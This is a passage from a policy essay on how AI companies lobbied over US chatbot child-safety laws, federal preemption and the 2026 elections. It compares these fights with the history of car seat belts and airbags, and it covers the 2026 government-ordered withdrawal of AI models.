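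Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* blamed the veto on this pressure. The lobbying is well documented, but there is no equivalent of the Oval Office tape to show how it affected Newsom. He also had a respectable reason to refuse the bill, which might have shut minors out of chatbots altogether. The veto did delay regulation. Newsom signed a stricter law eleven months later, and most of its duties start in July 2027.

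### Offering a milder bill

Several trade groups at first opposed both California bills, but they accepted SB 243 after its author, Senator Steve Padilla, agreed to amendments that removed independent audits, delayed some requirements and exempted certain video games and smart speakers. Ford had similarly promoted the ignition interlock as an alternative to airbags.

Common Sense, the Tech Oversight Project and California's paediatricians then withdrew their support. The paediatricians feared that parents would think their children were protected when they were not. Padilla replied that a bill protects nobody until a governor signs it. Two people told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the amendments. Padilla's argument holds up fairly well. SB 243 took effect in January 2026, its suicide protocol covers adults as well as children, and it did not stop the legislature from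 passing a stronger law the next year.

Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under both proposals, the measure with more votes would win, so OpenAI's milder measure could have cancelled the stricter one even if voters approved both.

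On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026), it would have made companies estimate or check users' ages, and banned targeting advertising at children and sharing their data without a parent's consent. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said in its announcement that competing measures would have confused voters. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign.

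LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two other child-safety groups argued that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. The measure covered "severe harms", a term the groups thought left out emotional distress. John Bennett, director of one of the groups, pointed out that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure once voters had passed it. In March a wider coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw it. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the request, objected that the measure would limit families' ability to sue.

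Bennett's worry was reasonable, though Adam's Law later passed both houses with far more than two-thirds of the vote. The threshold would have mattered most for changes the companies opposed.

Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* cites a San Francisco Standard report that some people involved in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition had not known that OpenAI was paying for it. But OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the company signed on 8 January, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's name. The funding was therefore on the public record, but people the coalition recruited could easily have missed it.

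The sponsors eventually abandoned the measure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), legislators then introduced two bills meant to build on the measure's framework, and one of them became Adam's Law. OpenAI had tried to pre-empt a strict measure with a mild one, but the result was a law that regulates its products in considerable detail.

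### Negotiating Adam's Law

*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations over Adam's Law. OpenAI explained how its products differ from social media, which keeps people scrolling. Anthropic got itself excluded from the law because it does not allow users under 18. The exclusion is fair if the company really keeps children out, but an age limit in the terms of service would not be enough to do that.

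In June the bill required operators to notify a parent with a linked account within 12 hours if a child appeared to be at substantial risk. A version later that summer gave operators the option of a crisis line instead. The people Forlini interviewed would not say which points had been most contentious, so it is unclear whether a company asked for this change or legislators made it for the children's sake.

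After the bill passed, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary wrote that it would "set the standard for AI youth safety". A company that cannot get a single national rule from Congress may do nearly as well if other states copy a law it helped negotiate.

### Waiting for the child to give their age

Carmakers spent heavily to promote belt-use laws, which put the duty on the person in the seat. Some chatbot bills do something similar by protecting a child only if the company has been told, or is nearly certain, that the user is a child.

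Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, describes two state bills whose wording limited their rules for children. Arizona's applied those rules only to "an account holder who is a minor", which left out a child using a free chatbot without an account. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" about the user's age. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for stricter rules, called such wording a "technical loophole".

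Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to the Hawaii wording for the opposite reason. It argued that companies might have to check everyone's age or collect more data on people's behaviour, and that there is no way to verify a minor's age without invading privacy. This is a real burden, and adults would bear much of it. But it doesn't justify the Arizona wording, because a company can protect children without identifying them if it gives the same safeguards to everyone whose age it doesn't know.

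### Google and the exemptions

Legislators in Hawaii, Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska introduced very similar bills in early 2026. Transformer found that all six bills followed the structure of a new Oregon law but added limits on who could sue and on when a company had to treat a user as a child. All but Georgia's also exempted chatbots housed within another service.

That exemption could have covered some of the most widely used chatbots, since Google and Meta build theirs into other products. It has no obvious safety purpose, because a chatbot inside a search engine or a messaging app is as dangerous to a suicidal teenager as one with its own website. A small exemption can undo much of a rule, as the latch on automatic belts did.

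Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators. Similar wording in six states suggests coordination but does not prove who wrote it. In September, McQue's investigation for NPR went further, describing Google as drafting chatbot laws around the country, with technology companies seeking exemptions for some of their main products.

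Five of the six states now have chatbot laws. In the sixth, Arizona, the governor vetoed a bill. ZwillGen, a law firm, finds that Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also excuse the developer of a model if another company uses it to build a chatbot that breaks the law. This exemption is easier to defend, because the company that runs a chatbot chooses its character and its customers. But if the model responds badly to people in crisis, the developer may be the only one able to fix it.

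Georgia and Washington have a better way of writing exemptions, because theirs depend on what the chatbot does rather than where the company has put it. Both states exempt customer-service bots unless the bot sustains a relationship with the user or provokes an emotional response.

Safety advocates write model bills too. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reports that more than 70 organisations endorsed the People-First Model Chatbot Bill, and that legislators in Arizona and Vermont introduced versions of it. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* argues that chatbots are products and their makers should be as accountable for harm as the makers of faulty airbags. Legislators with small staffs need outside help with drafting. The advocates put their names on their draft, however, so legislators and reporters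 know whose interests it might reflect.

### One federal rule in place of fifty

The 1966 Act displaced state rules for cars only where a federal standard had taken their place. AI companies and their allies in Washington have sought broader limits on state rules. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with no federal standard to replace the state laws. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that the company supported "the goal of a strong, national approach". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

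In December 2025, President Trump tried another route, signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* explains that the order cannot itself displace state law, because only Congress or a federal court can do that. The order also asked Congress not to preempt state laws on child safety. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) credits this exception with opening the way for states of both parties to regulate chatbots. The exception may also help explain why so many state bills are about children, though the deaths of teenagers were reason enough for such bills.

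In March 2026 the White House published a framework for national AI policy. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* describes its focus as preempting state regulation. Congress has since considered two narrower proposals:

- **The GUARD Act** would set national standards for companion chatbots and might displace the state ones. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously.
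- **The FRONTIER Act** comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft in June would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

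The word "development" could cause disputes over rules on behaviour. A law that forbids chatbots to flatter children sounds like a rule about use, but companies reduce flattery largely by changing how they train a model, which is part of development. Unless Congress explicitly protects behavioural rules, companies could ask judges to decide whether federal law overrides each one, as happened with airbags in *Geier*.

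Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' midterm victory to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could also bring a federal standard. A deal will still be difficult. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that Democrats would want exceptions for more than child safety, and that each one would probably lose Republican votes. The larger Democratic majorities weaken that argument, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants preemption.

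### What the patchwork costs

Companies want one rule because they would otherwise have to follow laws from up to fifty legislatures. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). But *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) finds the twelve state laws passed by mid-2026 "more alike than they are different".

Companies can easily handle some differences between the states' rules. A company that reminds minors every hour and adults every three hours that they are talking to an AI will meet every state's timetable. Other differences are harder. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover almost any public service that mainly simulates conversation, while other states cover only chatbots that can sustain a relationship. The states also differ on when a company should know that a user is a child and on who can sue. Future of Privacy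 Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists a proposal in Tennessee to make some violations a felony.

Following the strictest state's rule everywhere is simple, but it gives that state power over chatbots in all the others. A company that applied New York's ban on chatbots expressing opinions to children across the country would be applying it to teenagers in Texas, where legislators never voted for it.

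The burden falls hardest on small companies because much of the cost of complying does not depend on how many users a company has. Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with each state's law costs $50,000 in legal advice and engineering. Complying in all fifty states would then cost $2.5 million, which Google would barely notice but which could put a start-up out of business.

States still have good reasons to resist a single rule. Congress has passed very little on AI, and a state can respond quickly when someone gets hurt. JD Supra reports that 36 attorneys general from both parties warned Congress that preemption would have "disastrous consequences". EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Child-safety groups mostly want strict limits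 on products for children and a right for families to sue. A national law could provide both, but they fear it would be weaker than the state laws it replaced.

The obvious compromise is a federal standard that replaces state rules on the same subject but still allows lawsuits, as the 1966 Act did. A moratorium on state rules without a federal standard would spare companies from inconsistent rules, but it would leave users without rules to protect them.

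### Money in the 2026 elections

Henry Ford II gave nearly $50,000 to Nixon's 1972 campaign. The sums are now much larger. Political groups focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the midterms by 6 November, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Industry-aligned groups spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour stronger safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million.

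The main group on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which wants one federal law to override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. These gifts alone far exceed the industry side's reported spending on the midterms, so the group may have a lot left for 2028.

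It lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered, Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. All eleven candidates whom two anti-industry groups had targeted also lost. These results are weaker evidence about the power of money than they seem, because Democrats won more seats than almost anyone had predicted, and some of the losing candidates would have lost anyway.

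It is also unclear how much voters cared about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim still thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, but The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' success partly to anxiety about AI. The poll does not settle this, because people can call an issue important and still vote for the party they always support. It also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because they worry about their electricity bills. Voters in ten states opposed the industry on 40 of 41 local data-centre measures, but opposing data centres does not show support for limits on AI behaviour such as flattery.

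Politicians are treating the election result as a mandate anyway. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI safeguards and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hashim predicts a bill with mandatory testing of the most powerful models and narrower preemption than the FRONTIER Act. He also expects the election to make companies tone down their opposition so as not to upset Congress.

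### Objections that were right

Companies often know their products better than legislators do, and some of their complaints have been correct. CCIA fairly objected that AB 1064's restriction on "prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs" over accuracy was subjective, since sycophancy is hard to grade. California's later bill tried to define excessive sycophancy by its likely effect on the user's ability to make decisions. Applying that definition still requires judgement, but it does specify a harm.

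TechNet rightly objected that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243. The final law removed the overlap, but in a way that apparently left a gap in reminders for minors in early 2027. The American Innovators Network was right that compliance would cost start-ups proportionately more, and the final law requires audits only of larger operators.

Another common objection, that AB 1064's definition was too broad, was weaker. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, wrote that it would be hard to find an AI tool the definition did not cover. But the Raine family's lawsuit concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, so a definition that excluded such products would have missed one of the cases that prompted the law.

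One way to tell a sincere objection from a delaying tactic is to see how the objector responds once the problem is fixed. General Motors had real complaints about the crash dummy, but still wanted an indefinite delay after NHTSA resolved them all. In California, CCIA and Chamber of Progress praised SB 243 after Padilla amended it, while TechNet still had concerns and the American Innovators Network still asked for a veto. Even the praise is ambiguous, because supporting SB 243 was also a way to defeat AB 1064.

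Other lobbying mainly delayed regulation. The moratorium would not have fixed any defects in state laws. Removing independent audits from SB 243 did not make its remaining duties clearer or easier to meet, and the legislature restored audits for larger operators a year later.

### Who could play the insurers' part

The insurers who sued to save the passive-restraint rule had money, expertise and a financial interest in preventing harm, a combination that nobody in the chatbot debate has.

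Insurers of AI risks are the least promising candidates so far to push for safer AI. In late 2025 several insurance companies asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An insurer that does not cover a risk has no reason to spend money reducing it. This could change if AI companies start buying a lot of insurance against lawsuits over their chatbots, because insurers could then demand safeguards or charge more to companies that lack them.

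Plaintiffs' lawyers have the clearest financial interest. JD Supra counts 58 lawsuits over chatbots. Lawyers who take a share of the damages can represent families who could not otherwise pay them, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records. But these lawyers are paid only after someone gets hurt, and a private settlement may end a case before the public learns much from it. Their influence also depends on laws that let individuals sue. Where only the attorney general can enforce a law, as in the most restrictive of the six state bills, a shortage of staff may limit enforcement.

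Parents' groups have more moral authority than money. Bereaved parents have testified to Congress, and few legislators want to vote against them. The groups can also be divided. When Common Sense negotiated with OpenAI on its own over the ballot measure, its former allies attacked the result.

A rival laboratory has the money and technical knowledge to lobby for rules on AI behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. But Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may prefer rules that cost its rivals more. The limits on chatbots for children are an extreme case, because Anthropic does not serve children and would lose little by supporting the limits.

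OpenAI has emphasized such conflicts of interest. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* describes the company's efforts to find out who funds its critics. The question is legitimate, but some of the evidence was weak. OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk was connected to one group because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, but the owners said they had named the company after the street.

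The safety movement's campaign groups now have more money than any of the others, but many of their donors worry mainly about catastrophes caused by much more powerful systems than companion chatbots. They might accept a federal law on those systems that also overrode state chatbot rules. Transformer's article on preemption warns them that abandoning the rest of the coalition would backfire, because they will need its help in later fights.

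None of these groups has anything like the insurers' claims data. The AI companies hold the chat logs, and outsiders mostly see them when a family finds one or a court orders a company to produce one. The June version of SB 1119 would have given the attorney general confidential audit reports and let approved researchers study anonymised results, which could have allowed outsiders to estimate how often chatbots cause harm.

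## Where the comparison between cars and AI fails

Supporters and opponents of AI rules both cite the history of car safety, but some of the lessons they draw fit the record of airbags and automatic seat belts better than others. Cars also differ from chatbots in ways that can strengthen or weaken the case for a mandate.

### Lessons people have drawn from cars

In September 2024 Governor Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should govern advanced AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), uses seat belts to argue that safety rules need not hold back innovation, and that a technology can thrive under regulation that does not impair its main purpose. Seat belts save lives without stopping a car from getting people where they want to go, and American carmakers stayed competitive after the government required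 belts.

The interlock rule supports that condition, because it did stop people from driving if they hadn't buckled their seat belts, and Congress soon banned it. But that account makes the seat-belt story look easier than it was. It goes from the 1968 requirement to install belts to a 1984 poll in which 65% of Americans opposed laws on wearing them, though installing belts and getting people to wear them were separate fights. Carmakers had installed the belts, but in 1984 only 14% of drivers wore them. Most of the benefit came after states began to fine people who didn't.

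Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) named their paper *Unsafe at any AUC* after *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Nader's 1965 book about the car industry. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They argue that AI developers mistake good test scores for safety and blame users for failures, much as carmakers once blamed drivers. They think safety depends on the whole system of people, companies, incentives and machines, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended.

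The history of airbags supports this. The airbags that killed children had mostly worked as designed, and the deaths fell after both carmakers and parents made changes. Kroll and colleagues are also wary of relying on technical fixes, but the airbag is one, and it has saved about 70,000 lives. Spreading responsibility across a whole system can also suit manufacturers. Carmakers that wanted to avoid the airbag requirement stressed the driver's duty to buckle up.

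Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw a lesson against regulation in R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have created a federal framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Safety groups warned that the public would become crash test dummies, and both bills failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer argue that excessive caution leads to deaths that new technology could have prevented, which they describe as an "invisible graveyard".

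Delay can certainly kill, as the Department of Transportation admitted when it postponed the passive-restraint rule in 1981. But Frazier and Thierer concede that opponents of the bills are not to blame for all 278,000 deaths, and they don't estimate how many they are to blame for. Suppose the bills had put driverless cars on 1% of the country's miles throughout those years, with 80% fewer deaths per mile. They would have prevented about

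278,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 2,200 deaths,

which is a serious loss but under 1% of the total. Even that may be generous. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) was still describing test cars with safety drivers on board, and looking forward to the day when such cars would work reliably. In the airbag fight, moreover, safety advocates wanted the new technology sooner and most manufacturers wanted to wait.

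Three years earlier, Frazier had drawn a different lesson in *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, published in The Regulatory Review. He proposed a body modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that would test AI products and publish the results, so that customers would demand safer ones. This is a good idea, but publicity alone did not sell many airbags. Demand rose sharply once people had seen airbags work in ordinary cars, and a federal rule had helped put them there.

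Third Bit's blog post *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* claims that the data showed substantial reductions in deaths "at every step" of car regulation. The overall trend supports this, but some steps do not. The belt buzzer did almost nothing, and the first passenger airbags made the front seat more dangerous for children, as carmakers had warned.

### What a rule takes away, and whom it protects

A seat belt doesn't affect a car's main function, but a rule on AI behaviour may change the main thing people use the product for. New York's limits on a chatbot's warmth and memory could do this for children. This makes a backlash more likely and weakens the case for such limits, but not for rules that leave the rest of the product unchanged.

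Cost is a weaker objection to AI rules than it was to airbag rules. Carmakers talked so much about the price per car because each airbag cost money to build. Once a company has trained a safeguard into a chatbot, extending it to another user costs little or nothing, unless the safeguard relies on a slower and more expensive model.

Drivers who left their belts off mostly endangered themselves, so opponents could reasonably ask why the government should overrule them. The same question applies to companion-chatbot laws, at least for adults. But some AI behaviour harms people who never used the product. In May 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. The vote was 197 to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). xAI sued to overturn the ban but did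 not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images.

When the harm falls on people other than the user, the case for regulation is stronger but enforcement is harder. Drivers who disabled the seat belt interlock gave up some of their own protection, whereas someone who wants a fake nude image of a colleague loses nothing by finding a tool without safeguards.

### Counting the harm

NHTSA knew how many people died on the roads each year, and its investigators examined individual airbag deaths. Nobody keeps a comparable national count of deaths linked to chatbots. A crash leaves a wrecked car and a police report, but a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot may look like any other suicide unless a relative finds the logs.

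Even complete records would not settle what caused each death. If a third of adults use a chatbot every week, about a third of adults who die by suicide will probably have used one in their last week, even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots, or compare one product with another.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harms that appear after an AI product's release. Many cases would go unreported, so the reports would not give a reliable rate of harm, but they could reveal a pattern, as NHTSA's case files did for infants seated in front of airbags.

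The lack of data makes an AI rule harder to justify and, just as importantly, makes a harmful rule harder to detect. NHTSA weakened airbags because it had counted the children they killed. A state that requires a reminder every three hours has no similar way to learn whether the reminders hurt lonely users.

### Months instead of decades

Airbags spread slowly, since even a requirement for every new car would have reached only about a tenth of the cars on the road in its first year. A company can change a chatbot in a day, either for everyone or for a single state. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had already changed its chatbot, Grok, in Minnesota before a judge ruled on the nudification ban.

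Mistakes in AI systems spread quickly, as OpenAI's sycophantic update did in April 2025. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. A badly designed rule could also affect every user at once, but legislators usually take much longer to fix a law, which is a good reason to let an agency adjust the details.

AI also changes faster than cars, so the same delay in regulation matters more. NHTSA's first notice about passive restraints came twenty years before every new car had to have one. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for about 15 months, and 16 models with that lifespan would fit into twenty years. Bommasani and colleagues argue that society has only a fraction of the time to deal with AI that it took to deal with seat belts.

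Ordinary vehicle standards are not designed to keep up with technology that changes as fast as AI. NHTSA began considering a safety standard for electric vehicles in 1991 and issued it in 2010, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Standards can also hold back improvements. Carmakers in Europe have been able to sell cars with cameras in place of side mirrors since 2016, but American buyers still could not get them in 2022 because the US standard was written for mirrors.

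AI products are replaced quickly, which is a reason to regulate early and to avoid rules that name particular features. Rules that limit harm to people should last longer. NHTSA could keep limiting the force on a person's chest as cars changed, because the human body stayed the same. A ban on chatbots encouraging suicide should last equally well, while a rule requiring a reminder every three hours depends on how people use chatbots now.

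### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

AI companies may have a free-speech argument against rules on what their chatbots write, whereas carmakers had none against airbag rules. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to control speech, and courts have not settled whether it covers a chatbot's output.

Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source. Barthold also argues that companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails, much as social media platforms do when they decide what to show. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a worry that, without this protection, a government could dictate what chatbots say about political questions.

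Courts have mostly avoided the main question so far:

- **Character.AI, May 2025.** Judge Anne Conway let a lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death proceed. She was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision.
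- **Colorado's AI law, April 2026.** A judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law while the court considered xAI's request for a longer block, NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) reports. This did not decide whether the law was constitutional.
- **Personalised feeds, August 2026.** In a nearby case about social media, Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, explains that the judge saw such feeds as a mirror of the user's interests, not as the platform's speech.
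- **Nudification, September 2026.** Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. He called the constitutional issues complex and left them open, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He also refused to freeze the law during the appeal, but CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that a higher court has put it on hold.

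None of these decisions settles the question. FIRE, a free-speech group, points out that courts have blocked several state social media laws that resemble the chatbot laws. The risk of being blocked probably varies from rule to rule. New York's ban on chatbots expressing personal opinions to children looks more at risk than a limit on notifications, because the ban restricts what a chatbot may say, while a notification limit is closer to the rules on feeds.

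This difference is a reason against detailed rules on content. A defeat in court could be harder to reverse than the ban on the interlock. Congress relaxed that ban in 2012 by passing another law, but legislators cannot pass a law to overturn a Supreme Court ruling that the First Amendment forbids a rule.

### Users who go elsewhere

In 1974 a driver who hated the interlock could have it disconnected but could not easily buy a new car without one. A chatbot user, by contrast, can switch to a foreign service or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says that open-weight models are quickly becoming more popular in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a model's weights, the numbers that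 make it work, once it has published them. The developer cannot then add a safeguard to every copy. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) adds that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate these models.

Switching weakens a rule but need not defeat it. Suppose a rule halves some harm among people who stay with regulated chatbots, while those who leave face twice the harm they did before. If one in ten of the people at risk leaves, the total harm is

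0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65

of what it was, a fall of 35%. A third of them would have to leave before the rule did more harm than good.

These numbers are invented, and the share of users who leave would depend on the rule. Most people keep the default, as General Motors found when it offered airbags as an option. But the users most attached to a chatbot are probably the most likely to look for a substitute, and they may also be the most at risk.

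### Withdrawing a model after its release

A government could also let companies release any AI model they like, then withdraw those that prove dangerous. Car regulators have a similar power in recalls. The GW Regulatory Studies Center favours combining standards for mature equipment with recalls for flaws that nobody foresaw. A recall can happen before anyone gets hurt, but NHTSA's shift to recalls did little about crashes that weren't caused by defects.

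The US government tried something similar with AI in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on the voluntary review of powerful models. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

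David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government had set no standard in advance for judging who was right.

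A car recall is much slower than the AI recall was, because owners have to bring their cars in for repair. But the speed of the AI recall did harm. Anthropic objected to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and allied governments lost a tool that many were using to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. CEPA, a think tank, concluded that the recall order hurt the people defending against cyberattacks. The US government lifted the order on 1 July.

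The order's legal basis was doubtful too. Export law covers the release of technology to foreigners, but someone who asks a chatbot a question receives only an answer, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also notes that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, yet applied the order to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein found the legal theory at least plausible, particularly for the model's weights.

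The episode soon affected other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and reportedly received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Adam Conner, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the scheme is now voluntary in name only. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), he noted that the government had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models were covered. Some people in the industry even wanted to return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

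A recall power cannot replace rules set beforehand. Officials need a definition of a defect to order recalls fairly, and companies need to know that definition before they release a product. Without one, a company that fears a recall will ask officials for permission before release, so the recall power becomes a licensing system without published rules.

Withdrawing a product also works better for sudden dangers than for gradual ones. A tester can demonstrate a way past a safeguard in an afternoon, but it might take months to show that a chatbot is making teenagers more dependent on it. Removing the chatbot abruptly could distress those same teenagers, as the loss of GPT-4o distressed some of its users. Regulators also cannot retrieve an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

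No standard will foresee every danger, so the government needs some power to act after a model is released. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. War on the Rocks argues that the same process should apply to every developer. These protections would make it harder for officials to use the power against a company they dislike.

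A milder order might often be enough for companion chatbots. A regulator could make a company restore the previous version of a model while it fixes the new one, as OpenAI chose to do in April 2025. This would work only if the company had kept a safe earlier version, but a rule could require companies to do so.
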